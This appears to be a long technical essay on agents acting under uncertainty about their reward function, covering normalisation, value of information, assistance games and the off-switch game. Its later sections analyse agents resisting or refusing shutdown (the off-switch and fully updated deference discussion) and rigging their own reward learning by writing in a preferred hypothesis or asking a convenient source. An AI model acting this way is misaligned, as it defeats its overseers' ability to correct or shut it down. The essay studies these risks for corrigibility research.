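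They prefer variance because they think hypotheses with equal credence should have equal influence on the agent's decisions. In one argument, they start with a hypothesis that is indifferent between all options, and so has no influence, and measure any other hypothesis's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent one. If we treat the values a hypothesis assigns to the options as coordinates and use straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of those values, so equal influence requires equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. They find straight-line distance more natural but don't claim it is obviously correct.

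Their other argument is based on how much a theory would gain, by its own standards, if the agent gave it a tiny amount of extra credence. Under certain assumptions about the agent's initial uncertainty, variance normalisation is the only method that makes this gain equal for all theories. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change is worth, the argument instead supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options.

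Armstrong worked with them on the problem but reached a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls range normalisation the crudest method but finds that it has the best formal properties. One is that copying an option makes no difference. Suppose an agent can go to the door, go to the window or stand still, with credence 0.55 in a reward for the door and 0.45 in one for the window. If it divides each reward by its standard deviation across the three options, it goes to the door, because the standard deviations are equal. Now suppose it lists ten slightly different ways of walking to the door as separate options and weights all twelve options equally. The standard deviation becomes 0.37 for the door reward and 0.28 for the window reward, so the agent goes to the window. Under range normalisation it still goes to the door, because both rewards still have a range of 1.

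A sensible probability distribution could solve this by splitting one option's probability among its copies. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong accepts that sensitivity to copying is more reasonable when the agent has such a distribution. He also worries that the variance can change when the agent learns something every hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, so the agent couldn't safely leave such details out of its calculations.

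There is also a case for not normalising at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that fairness applies to people, not theories, and that if more is at stake under one theory, the calculation should reflect this. They disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything from equal influence about how theories actually compare. In the maze, if the designers valued a hundred turns of guarding the door a hundred times as much as one visit, normalisation would discard information that the agent needs.

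### Rescaling by what is still attainable

Armstrong writes that standard normalisation methods introduce small distortions but entirely remove the problem of easily satisfied rewards. The distortions aren't always small when the agent normalises by what it can achieve in its present situation.

An out-of-reach hypothesis has a range of zero, so range normalisation would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a hypothesis unnormalised, which is harmless because it doesn't affect the choice. But a hypothesis that is only just within reach can determine the choice. Suppose the agent has time either to visit the blue door or to wait by a blank wall where there is a one-in-a-million chance that a red door will appear. It considers only two hypotheses, "any door, once", with a credence of 0.30, and "red door, once", with a credence of 0.32. On the original scale, waiting is almost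 worthless. Range normalisation gives the best attainable return under each hypothesis the value 1, so waiting is worth 0.32 and visiting the blue door 0.30, and the agent waits. If the chance of a red door were exactly zero, the "red door, once" hypothesis would have no effect and the agent would visit the blue door.

Normalising again for each new decision can also produce circular preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method narrow if it normalises within each decision, and broad if it uses one scale for all decisions. They use three theories and three options to prove that every narrow method can produce circular preferences.

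| Theory | Credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method can use only each theory's preference between them, so the option backed by more credence wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. If the values in the table are already on a common scale, the expected values are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, which rank the options without a cycle.

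In the maze, repeated normalisation can make the agent abandon its plan. With the swapped credences and a discount factor of 0.5, the best attainable return at the start is 0.5 for a one-off reward and 1 for an each-turn reward. After dividing by these, going to the door and then staying at the window is worth 0.390, while going back to the door after the window is worth 0.389. The agent therefore initially plans to stay at the window.

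When the agent reaches the window, both one-off rewards have run out. Staying there would earn 1 if red objects give a reward each turn. Returning to the door would earn 0.5 if doors give a reward each turn, because the agent has to walk for two turns. The agent gives the red-object hypothesis a credence of 0.04 and the door hypothesis 0.06, so staying is worth 0.04 and returning 0.03. But if the agent normalises again, it divides the door's reward by 0.5, the most it can now earn under that hypothesis. Staying is still worth 0.04, but returning is now worth 0.06, so the agent goes back to the door. It has learned nothing new about the reward, and it could have predicted this change before its first step.

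The reversal does little harm here because the two plans were almost equally good. But rescaling has removed the length of the walk from the calculation. If the door were fifty steps away, the agent would divide by an even smaller number and still value the journey at 0.06. It would then give up 0.04 at the window for a journey worth about 10⁻¹⁶ on the original scale.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed rescaling the theories so that one more dollar is currently worth the same under each. This avoids giving weight to extreme outcomes that the agent would never choose, but the commenter then noticed a different fault. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is worth more under a theory that gets less money, so the method reduces that theory's weight and gives it still less money, until it gets nothing. Diminishing returns would normally lead the agent to share its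 resources among the theories, but this rescaling reverses their effect.

The agent can avoid these reversals by giving each hypothesis a permanent divisor cᵢ. It then maximises Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(π) ÷ cᵢ, which is an ordinary mixture of rescaled reward functions, so the earlier proof that a Bayesian agent has no reason to change its plan still applies. A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* similarly argues that, before the agent knows which outcomes are possible, a Pareto-optimal way of combining its preferences must not depend on which outcomes later turn out to be achievable.

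The agent still has to decide which situations to use when it sets the divisors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend averaging over all the decisions it might face, using the probabilities it held before it had any evidence, because a scale based on its current beliefs would change as it learned more. They accept that this would be hard in practice, but their aim is to say which choice is right, not to give a procedure for finding it.

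The choice of situations to normalise over matters even in the numbered maze. In the training mazes, every episode ended at the red door, so the best attainable return was the same under all six hypotheses. Normalising over those mazes would therefore leave the relative sizes of the rewards unchanged. With the swapped credences and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would then go to the window first, then go to the door and stay there. If it normalised over the new maze instead, it would go to the door, then the window, then back to the door. The more long episodes the agent includes when normalising, the less weight it gives to the each-turn hypotheses.

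## Acting before the reward function is known, and paying to learn it

An agent may do badly by acting on its current credences, even if the scale of its rewards is settled. If it expects to learn more about its reward function soon, it may do better to wait, keep several choices open, or give up some reward to get an answer.

### Two rooms that lock

An agent stands in a hallway with a room on each side. One room gives a reward of 1 for every turn the agent spends in it, and the other gives nothing. Each door locks behind the agent, so it can enter only one room. The agent has credence 0.6 that the left room gives the reward and 0.4 that the right one does. A reward on turn t is again multiplied by a discount of 0.9 to the power t.

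If the agent enters the left room on turn 1, it earns 9 if that room has the reward and nothing if it doesn't, so it expects 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Suppose its designers will tell it at the end of turn 1 which room has the reward. If it waits in the hallway and then enters the correct room on turn 2, it earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, whichever room that is. Waiting reduces the highest possible return by a tenth but removes a 40% chance of earning nothing.

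Like the left-or-right robot that ignored the note, an agent that planned for its current mean reward function wouldn't wait, because it would value waiting a turn and then entering the left room at only 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86.

Waiting for the message can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. If the message gives the correct room with probability r, waiting for it and then following it is worth 8.1r, so the agent should wait if r is above two thirds.

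Nor does the answer have to come at a known time. Suppose it arrives with probability q on each turn, whichever room pays. If W is the value of waiting until it arrives, then

W = 0.9 × (9q + (1 − q)W), which gives W = 8.1q ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q)

This is more than 5.4 when q is above 1/6. If the agent is more confident about one room, a prompt answer has to be more likely for this option to be better.

| Credence in the likelier room | Value of entering it now | Chance of an answer per turn above which waiting is better |
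|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | Never better |

If the agent knows q, a turn without an answer doesn't change its situation, so if it was right to wait once, it should keep waiting. If it doesn't know whether anyone will reply, each silent turn makes a reply less likely. Suppose it has credence 0.6 that the designers reply with probability 0.5 each turn, and 0.4 that they never reply. The chance of an answer on the first turn is 0.30. It falls to 0.21 after one silent turn and to 0.14 after two, which is below 1/6, so the agent should wait for two turns and then enter the left room.

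Waiting is worthwhile here only because of the locks. If the agent could change rooms in one turn, it would enter the left room immediately, collect an expected 0.54 on turn 1, and move if the answer was the other room. This plan would be worth 8.64, more than waiting in the hallway.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone who replaces uncertain future benefits with their expected values will be too ready to make decisions that can't be undone, such as developing a wilderness, if more information will arrive later. In the two-room example, waiting is worth 8.1 if the agent takes the coming answer into account and 4.86 if it doesn't. The difference of 3.24 corresponds to what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

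### When someone will reveal the reward function later

The two-room example is a simple case of the general problem treated in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022). The paper describes the problem as an assistance game, in which a human and an agent both try to maximise the same reward function but only the human knows what it is. In this version, the human reveals the whole reward function at some time t. The agent can learn nothing about it before then and can't influence when t comes.

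After the revelation, the agent simply follows the best policy for the true reward function. What it has to choose is how to act until then. For each state s, let V̄*(s) be the return the agent could expect from s if it were about to learn the truth:

V̄*(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (the best return under Rᵢ starting from s)

The theorem is that the agent should choose its early actions to maximise the expected value of

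R̄(s₀) + γ R̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹ R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ V̄*(sₜ)

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states it passes through. The terms before the last are its mean reward while it waits. The last term measures how well placed it will be, on average over the hypotheses, when it learns which one is right. (Turner and colleagues state the theorem with a rescaled version of V̄* that leaves out the current turn's reward, which they call POWER.)

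V̄* is the average of the best returns achievable under each candidate reward function. From the hallway it is 9, because the best policy for each candidate enters the room that is correct under that candidate. Planning for the mean reward function instead finds the single policy with the highest average return, which is only 5.4.

The problem becomes much simpler if the chance of revelation is the same on every turn. If that chance is q, the agent can plan as if its reward function were

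R′(s) = (1 − q) R̄(s) + q V̄*(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − q)γ. The discount is steeper because this plan matters only as long as nobody has revealed the true reward function. The agent can then use the ordinary planning methods that work for a known reward function. In general, planning under this kind of uncertainty is PSPACE-hard, which makes it impractical for all but small problems.

We can check the formula against the two rooms. In the hallway, the mean reward is 0 and V̄* is 9, so R′ is 9q. In the left room, the mean reward is 0.6 and V̄* is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so R′ is 0.6(1 − q) + 6q, or 0.6 + 5.4q. The two rewards are equal at q = 1/6, the same threshold as before.

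As q approaches 0, R′ approaches the mean reward function, and an agent that nobody will correct does best by maximising the mean. As q approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on V̄*, so the agent should move to the state from which it can best pursue the candidates on the next turn. Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which only one of these considerations matters. If every state has the same mean reward, only the ability to pursue the candidates later matters. The same is true without discounting, because the endless period after the revelation outweighs any finite wait. If every state leaves the agent equally able to pursue the candidates, only the mean reward matters.

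The paper compares the agent to a taxi driver who has no passenger and waits where a range of likely customers would be easy to reach. But it warns that an agent sharing its surroundings with people might preserve its own options by preventing them from correcting it or by moving out of their reach. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent can't affect when the human reveals the reward function.

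### An experiment with two gridworlds

Turner and colleagues use the theorem to explain what it means for an agent to avoid side effects. An agent that breaks furniture while crossing a room can achieve less if its designers turn out to care about furniture. They tested this idea in two small grid environments. In Options, the agent had to reach a goal and could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way. In Damage, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth.

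The experiment compared two agents. The first followed the best policy for the reward at the goal. The second used attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. Twenty randomly generated reward functions stood in for those other goals. Neither agent saw the reward functions used in the evaluation.

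Each episode lasted 20 turns, and the experimenters corrected the agent at turn 10. An agent's score was the reward it had earned by then under the true reward function, plus the best return available from the state it had reached. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 every turn forever is worth 250.

| True reward function | AUP agent's lead in Options | AUP agent's lead in Damage |
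|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions, mean lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random reward functions, median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Share of the random functions on which it led | 78% | 49% |
| 1 at the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The same rewards with the signs reversed | −2 | −20 |

The AUP agent was far ahead when the designers disliked the side effect and only slightly behind when they wanted it. An agent that waits to push the crate loses ten turns of reward, while one that pushes it too early loses the reward for every turn afterwards. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, the large leads are unsurprising because AUP was designed for cases like these. The random reward functions are a fairer test, and the AUP agent did clearly better on them only in Options. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

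The experiment supports the score as a measure of how much an agent avoids side effects, but it doesn't test whether an agent with explicit credences would find the best policy. AUP isn't derived from the theorem, and the paper leaves open under what conditions AUP would solve the game. The paper also notes that the agent's uncertainty about the reward may be as hard for designers to specify as the reward itself.

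### What an answer is worth

An agent that can obtain an answer by its own efforts needs to know how much reward to give up for it. The value of information is the increase in expected return from learning something before acting:

Σₑ P(e) × max_π Σᵢ pᵢ(e) Vᵢ(π) − max_π Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(π)

Here e runs over the possible answers, pᵢ(e) is the agent's credence in Rᵢ after hearing e, and max_π is the maximum over policies. In the first term, the agent can choose a different policy after each answer, while in the second it must choose one policy before hearing any answer.

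This value can't be negative if getting the answer doesn't reduce the agent's return and the agent can't influence the answer, because the agent could ignore it and follow its original plan for the same expected return. The value is positive only if at least one possible answer would make a different plan better. In the two-room example, an answer before the first turn would raise the expected return from 5.4 to 9, so its value is 3.6. Waiting a turn for it lowers the expected return by 0.9, which leaves a gain of 2.7.

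In the numbered maze, with the original credences and a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan without an answer is worth 0.889. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would go straight to the correct object and stay there. It would earn 0.9 under either one-off hypothesis it can satisfy and 9 under either each-turn hypothesis:

0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 9 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.35

A full answer is therefore worth 1.35 − 0.889 = 0.461 at the start.

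Once the agent has visited both objects and is standing at the window, only the answer "any door, each turn", which has a credence of 0.04, would change what it does. If the agent learned that this was right, it would return to the door and earn 8.1 instead of nothing. A full answer is therefore worth 0.04 × 8.1 = 0.324.

This assumes that "any door, once" and "any red object, once" are satisfied and keep their combined credence of 0.50. If evidence has refuted them instead, the credence in every remaining hypothesis doubles, with "any door, each turn" rising to 0.08, and a full answer is worth 0.648. The agent stays at the window in both cases, because doubling all the remaining credences doesn't change which action is best. But if asking reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, it should ask only if the two hypotheses have been refuted.

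Narrower questions can be worth as much as the full answer, or nothing at all.

| Question | At the start | At the window, one-off hypotheses satisfied | At the window, one-off hypotheses refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the six hypotheses is right? | 0.461 | 0.324 | 0.648 |
| Does the blue door, the red window or neither count? | 0.461 | 0.324 | 0.648 |
| Does the reward come once or every turn? | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
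| Is the goal a red door? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking which object counts is as useful as asking both which object counts and whether the reward repeats. An agent that knows the door counts, for example, should go there and stay, whether the reward comes once or every turn. Asking only whether the reward repeats is worth a little at the start, because the agent would skip the door if it learned that the reward came every turn. Once the agent has visited both objects, that question is worth nothing, because the agent stays at the window whatever the answer is.

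The question about red doors is worthless here, even though it concerns two hypotheses with a combined credence of 0.40, including the most probable one. If the answer is yes, the agent can earn no reward in this maze. If it is no, the other credences all rise by the same factor and the best plan stays the same. An agent that asked whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty might well ask this one. The question would be worth something if a red door might appear later, because the answer could then change what the agent does.

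### Choosing a question and what to do meanwhile

People often take time to reply, and the agent has to do something in the meantime. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, argue that it should choose what to ask jointly with how to act while it waits for the answer. They consider a robot that knows its environment, assigns probabilities to a finite list of reward functions and can question a human operator, who replies truthfully after a random delay. The robot incurs a penalty for interrupting the operator.

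The expected return from asking a question combines the penalty for asking, the mean reward the robot earns while it waits, and the return it can expect after the reply, given its position and updated credences at that point.

The numbered maze shows why the two choices depend on each other. Suppose the agent asks at the start which object counts and hears the answer at the end of turn 1. It can stand still for that turn or walk to either object.

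| While waiting | Expected reward on turn 1 | Expected return after the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 1.215 | 1.215 |
| Go to the door | 0.306 | 0.907 | 1.213 |
| Go to the window | 0.234 | 0.996 | 1.230 |

The agent's best first move is to the door if it hasn't asked the question, but to the window if an answer is on its way, even though going to the window earns less on the first turn. Arriving quickly is especially valuable under the each-turn hypotheses, and the one for the window is more probable than the one for the door. The agent loses the same amount by walking to the wrong object on either side, because it will turn straight back when it gets the answer.

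Cohn and colleagues find the best behaviour for each possible question by treating the reply as the end of a short planning problem, with a final reward for being in a good position. They then choose the question with the highest total. The method is myopic because it ignores any questions the robot might ask later. It would therefore assign no value to a question that only helped the robot choose the next one.

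The slowest part is working out the best plan after every possible answer to every possible question. The algorithm saves time by grouping answers that lead to similar mean reward functions. If two mean reward functions never differ by more than ε on any step, their best returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.01 per step changes the best return by at most 0.1, so the algorithm can often use one calculation for a whole group.

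### Assistance compared with reward learning

A common way to build such an agent is to learn the reward function first and then plan for it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2021) compares this with assistance, in which a single policy both learns and acts. An assistance agent can start on work that is useful under every hypothesis, ask questions when the answers become relevant, and plan what to do after each reply. In the maze, it would wait to ask about red doors until it saw one, while an agent that learned its reward function before setting out might spend time asking about them at the start.

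*AssistanceZero* (2025) makes a similar criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their responses. A model trained to produce a highly rated response in a single turn has little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants or to ask a clarifying question. But assistance is also difficult, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation and the agent needs a model of how people will respond to its actions. *AssistanceZero* reports that complex assistance games can nevertheless be solved in practice.

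The model of the human matters because people often answer through their actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants the first shape, the only good next move is a block at the side. If the human wants the second shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good.

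Suppose the robot assumes that the human ignores it and chooses at random among the best moves. It then expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the human wants the first shape and 0.5 if the human wants the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b), however rational it believes the human to be. With a prior of 0.3, the posterior is 0.46, so the robot completes the second shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. When b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape cannot prevent the robot from building the second.

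Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by placing a block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. In the class of games they study, one such move identifies the goal, whatever the robot's prior. The value of a message depends on how the sender chose it, as in the puzzle of the three prisoners. Critics object that a person who doesn't choose moves this way could mislead the robot. The reply is that such a robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

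In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that repeatedly interacts with a human whose preference can change from one round to the next. The assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure performance by "assistance regret", the gap between the reward the pair earns and what it would have earned with the best joint policies in hindsight. They present the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

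### The off-switch game

A human who can turn an agent off is another source of information about the reward, because the human's decision shows whether the agent was about to do something harmful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to argue that an agent unsure of its reward function has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In the off-switch game, a robot doesn't know the value, U, that an action would have for the human. It can take the action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or turn the robot off.

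Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 6. If the human knows U and decides rationally, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human will stop the robot if U is −10. The difference of 2 is the value of learning whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

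The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's decision is related to U. If a shutdown were equally likely whether the action was good or bad, as with a power cut caused by lightning, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

Human error weakens the robot's incentive to wait. In the example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 10e, which is more than the 6 from acting immediately only if e is below 0.2. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only for a human who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

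Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a more realistic human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the first term. A confident robot has more to lose from being overruled, which increases the second. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

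*The Off-Switch Game* reports simulations in which a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The paper therefore doesn't recommend making a robot as uncertain as possible.

A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and uncertainty alone may not be enough.

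Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, get that information and then decide for itself.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers that incentive a fundamental problem with using uncertainty to make an agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

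An AI begins with three equally likely utility functions and believes that humans know which one is right. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong. It now assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of the other two. The AI could pursue either of them, maximise their mean or let the humans shut it down and pursue the right one themselves. It prefers shutdown if it expects the humans to achieve more true utility than it could by maximising the mean. This can be the case even if the humans are much less capable than the AI, because they know which utility function to pursue.

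Even then, the AI might not defer to humans. If the two remaining goals were paperclips and staples, it might do better by making half of each than by leaving the decision to humans. Arbital raises the more general difficulty that the AI could also avoid being shut down, learn everything it can about the true utility function and then maximise that.

In the two-room example, suppose the designers offer to shut the agent down and collect the reward themselves, less efficiently, for a return of 7. If the agent had to act on its present credences, it would accept, because entering the left room is worth only 5.4. But if it expected to find out for itself at the end of turn 1 which reward function is correct, it would refuse the offer even before learning anything, because waiting is worth 8.1.

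When no available answer could change what the agent does, the value of information is zero, and the agent has no reason to ask or defer in order to learn. This can happen while the agent is still uncertain about the reward function. If it can't resolve that uncertainty, it acts on the mean of the remaining hypotheses as if that mean were a fixed utility function. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI would then be no more corrigible than one given that function from the start.

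Designers couldn't prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn which hypothesis is right, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to humans. It would defer only if it believed that humans act on the right hypothesis and so would pursue the true utility function better than it could. But in that case it could learn which hypothesis is right by watching them.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, discussed the argument with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the robot can announce beforehand. If there is any chance the human would object, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot should wait for permission. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem with it.

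His other reply was that the example depends on a bad prior. The AI ends up certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave probability zero to everything people actually want. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included something that gave people 99.9% of the benefit, he thought an AI maximising it would probably still do much better than people could unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to become certain. It stops looking for evidence when the benefit of finding more no longer outweighs the drawbacks of searching, and it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects every learning rule that anyone can currently state to end with a mean reward function far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to shut down, but if people had made a mistake in the rule, the AI wouldn't let them shut it down.

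Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. The two-room numbers support this. If the agent is right about what the answer means, refusing to shut down earns 8.1 instead of 7 by the designers' standard, so the refusal does them no harm. But if the agent misreads the answer, or if neither of its hypotheses is right, it will make the same calculation and refuse with the same confidence. The value of information is an expectation under the agent's own credences, so the agent can't use it to detect that those credences are mistaken.

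Deference might last longer if the agent had a reason to keep its off switch working besides the value of information, because that reason could remain after the agent had nothing left to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of utilities chosen to guarantee corrigibility in a one-step off-switch game where the human and the agent may have different information.

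## When the agent can influence which hypotheses are eliminated

So far, the agent could decide whether to ask about its reward function but could not influence the answer. If it can influence the answer, for example by choosing whom to ask, it can raise its expected return by steering what it learns towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

In the numbered maze, with the original credences and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent expects a return of 0.889 if it acts without learning which hypothesis is right, and 1.35 if it learns this first. Suppose the designers have left a blank form for the name of the right hypothesis, and the agent will believe whatever it finds there. If the agent can fill in the form itself, it will write "any red object, each turn", go to the window and expect a return of 9, although it has found no evidence for that hypothesis, which had a credence of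 only 0.06. Even if filling in the form took 21 turns, the agent would expect 0.98, more than the 0.889 it expects if it acts without learning the answer.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward hypothesis a credence after every history that runs to the last turn.

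A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out facts that its actions can't change. Let μ stand for a possible environment, including whatever the designers want in it. The final credence in Rᵢ after a complete history H is then

pᵢ(H) = Σ_μ P(Rᵢ | μ) P(μ | H)

The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees, but the evidence only helps it work out which environment it is in. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes this as learning whose outcome depends only on an external fact.

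A learning process is riggable if the agent can change the expected final credences by choosing a different policy. (Armstrong and colleagues define this using the expected mean reward function. The two definitions can differ only if some hypotheses are mixtures of others.) Uninfluenceable processes are never riggable. If the agent has reached history h and follows policy π, its expected final credence is

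Σ_H P(H | h, π) pᵢ(H) = Σ_μ P(Rᵢ | μ) P(μ | h) = pᵢ(h)

and π doesn't appear on the right. This property is called conservation of expected evidence. An agent with credence 0.6 in the left room may end up at 1 or 0 after an honest answer, but its expected credence stays at 0.6 whether it asks or not.

The paper's main example is a child who could become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which is right. The first answer decides which reward function is correct. In the simplest version, the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whatever the child does. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what it believes about its parents.

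| The child's beliefs | Expected credence in "banker" after asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

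In the second row, the child can't push the average in either direction, but its choice of parent still matters when the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker reward function is then right if the child asks the mother, and the doctor reward function is right if it asks the father, so no fact about the world determines which is right before the child chooses whom to ask.

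In the third row, the child chooses its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because it would get 9, which is more than 1.

More generally, suppose the agent can earn at most G₁ under one hypothesis and G₂ under another, and can choose its final credence p in the first. Its expected return is pG₁ + (1 − p)G₂, which rises with p whenever G₁ is larger than G₂. The agent therefore has a reason to eliminate the hypothesis under which it can earn less. An agent that only updates on evidence has no such reason, because it can't choose p.

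### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the example. Money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 under the banker reward function. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and every turn costs 0.1 under both reward functions. Until the agent asks someone, its credence in each reward function stays at 0.5.

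The researchers compared this agent with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the right career is whatever the mother would say if asked. They also judged both agents by her answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
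| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent knows what its mother will say but visits her anyway, because the learning rule counts only an answer the agent has heard. The trip takes four extra turns and lowers the agent's return by 0.4 under both reward functions.

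In the second case, the agent avoids asking. The money has an expected value of 5 while the agent's credences are even, but it is worth nothing once a parent has said "doctor". Asking the father would leave the agent with 0.7 instead of 4.9, so his answer has a negative value. This was impossible when the agent had no influence over its learning.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it follows the wrong answer and ends with −0.3. Its average by the mother's standard is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. The agent has chosen a more convenient source over the right one, even though the process isn't riggable.

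### Why past rewards may count

If an agent's choices can affect its final credences, they can also affect how much its earlier actions turn out to have been worth. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge a policy by the reward function that the agent ends up with, applied to the whole history. The value of following policy π after history h is

V(π | h) = Σ_H P(H | h, π) Σᵢ pᵢ(H) Gᵢ(H)

where H runs over the complete histories that begin with h, pᵢ(H) is the final credence in Rᵢ, and Gᵢ(H) is the total reward under Rᵢ from the first turn onwards.

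Armstrong's *Reward function learning* illustrates this with a cooking-and-washing robot. The robot starts in a central square, with two uncooked pizzas one step north and a patch of mud one step south. Cooking the pizzas is worth 1 under the cooking reward function, and washing away the mud is worth 0.5 under the washing reward function. A lever one step west makes washing the correct reward function, and a lever two steps east makes cooking the correct one. The last lever the robot visits determines which is correct, and before it visits either, it assigns each reward function a credence of 0.5. Each turn subtracts 0.05 from the reward under both functions, except the last, when the robot ends the episode by walking into a wall.

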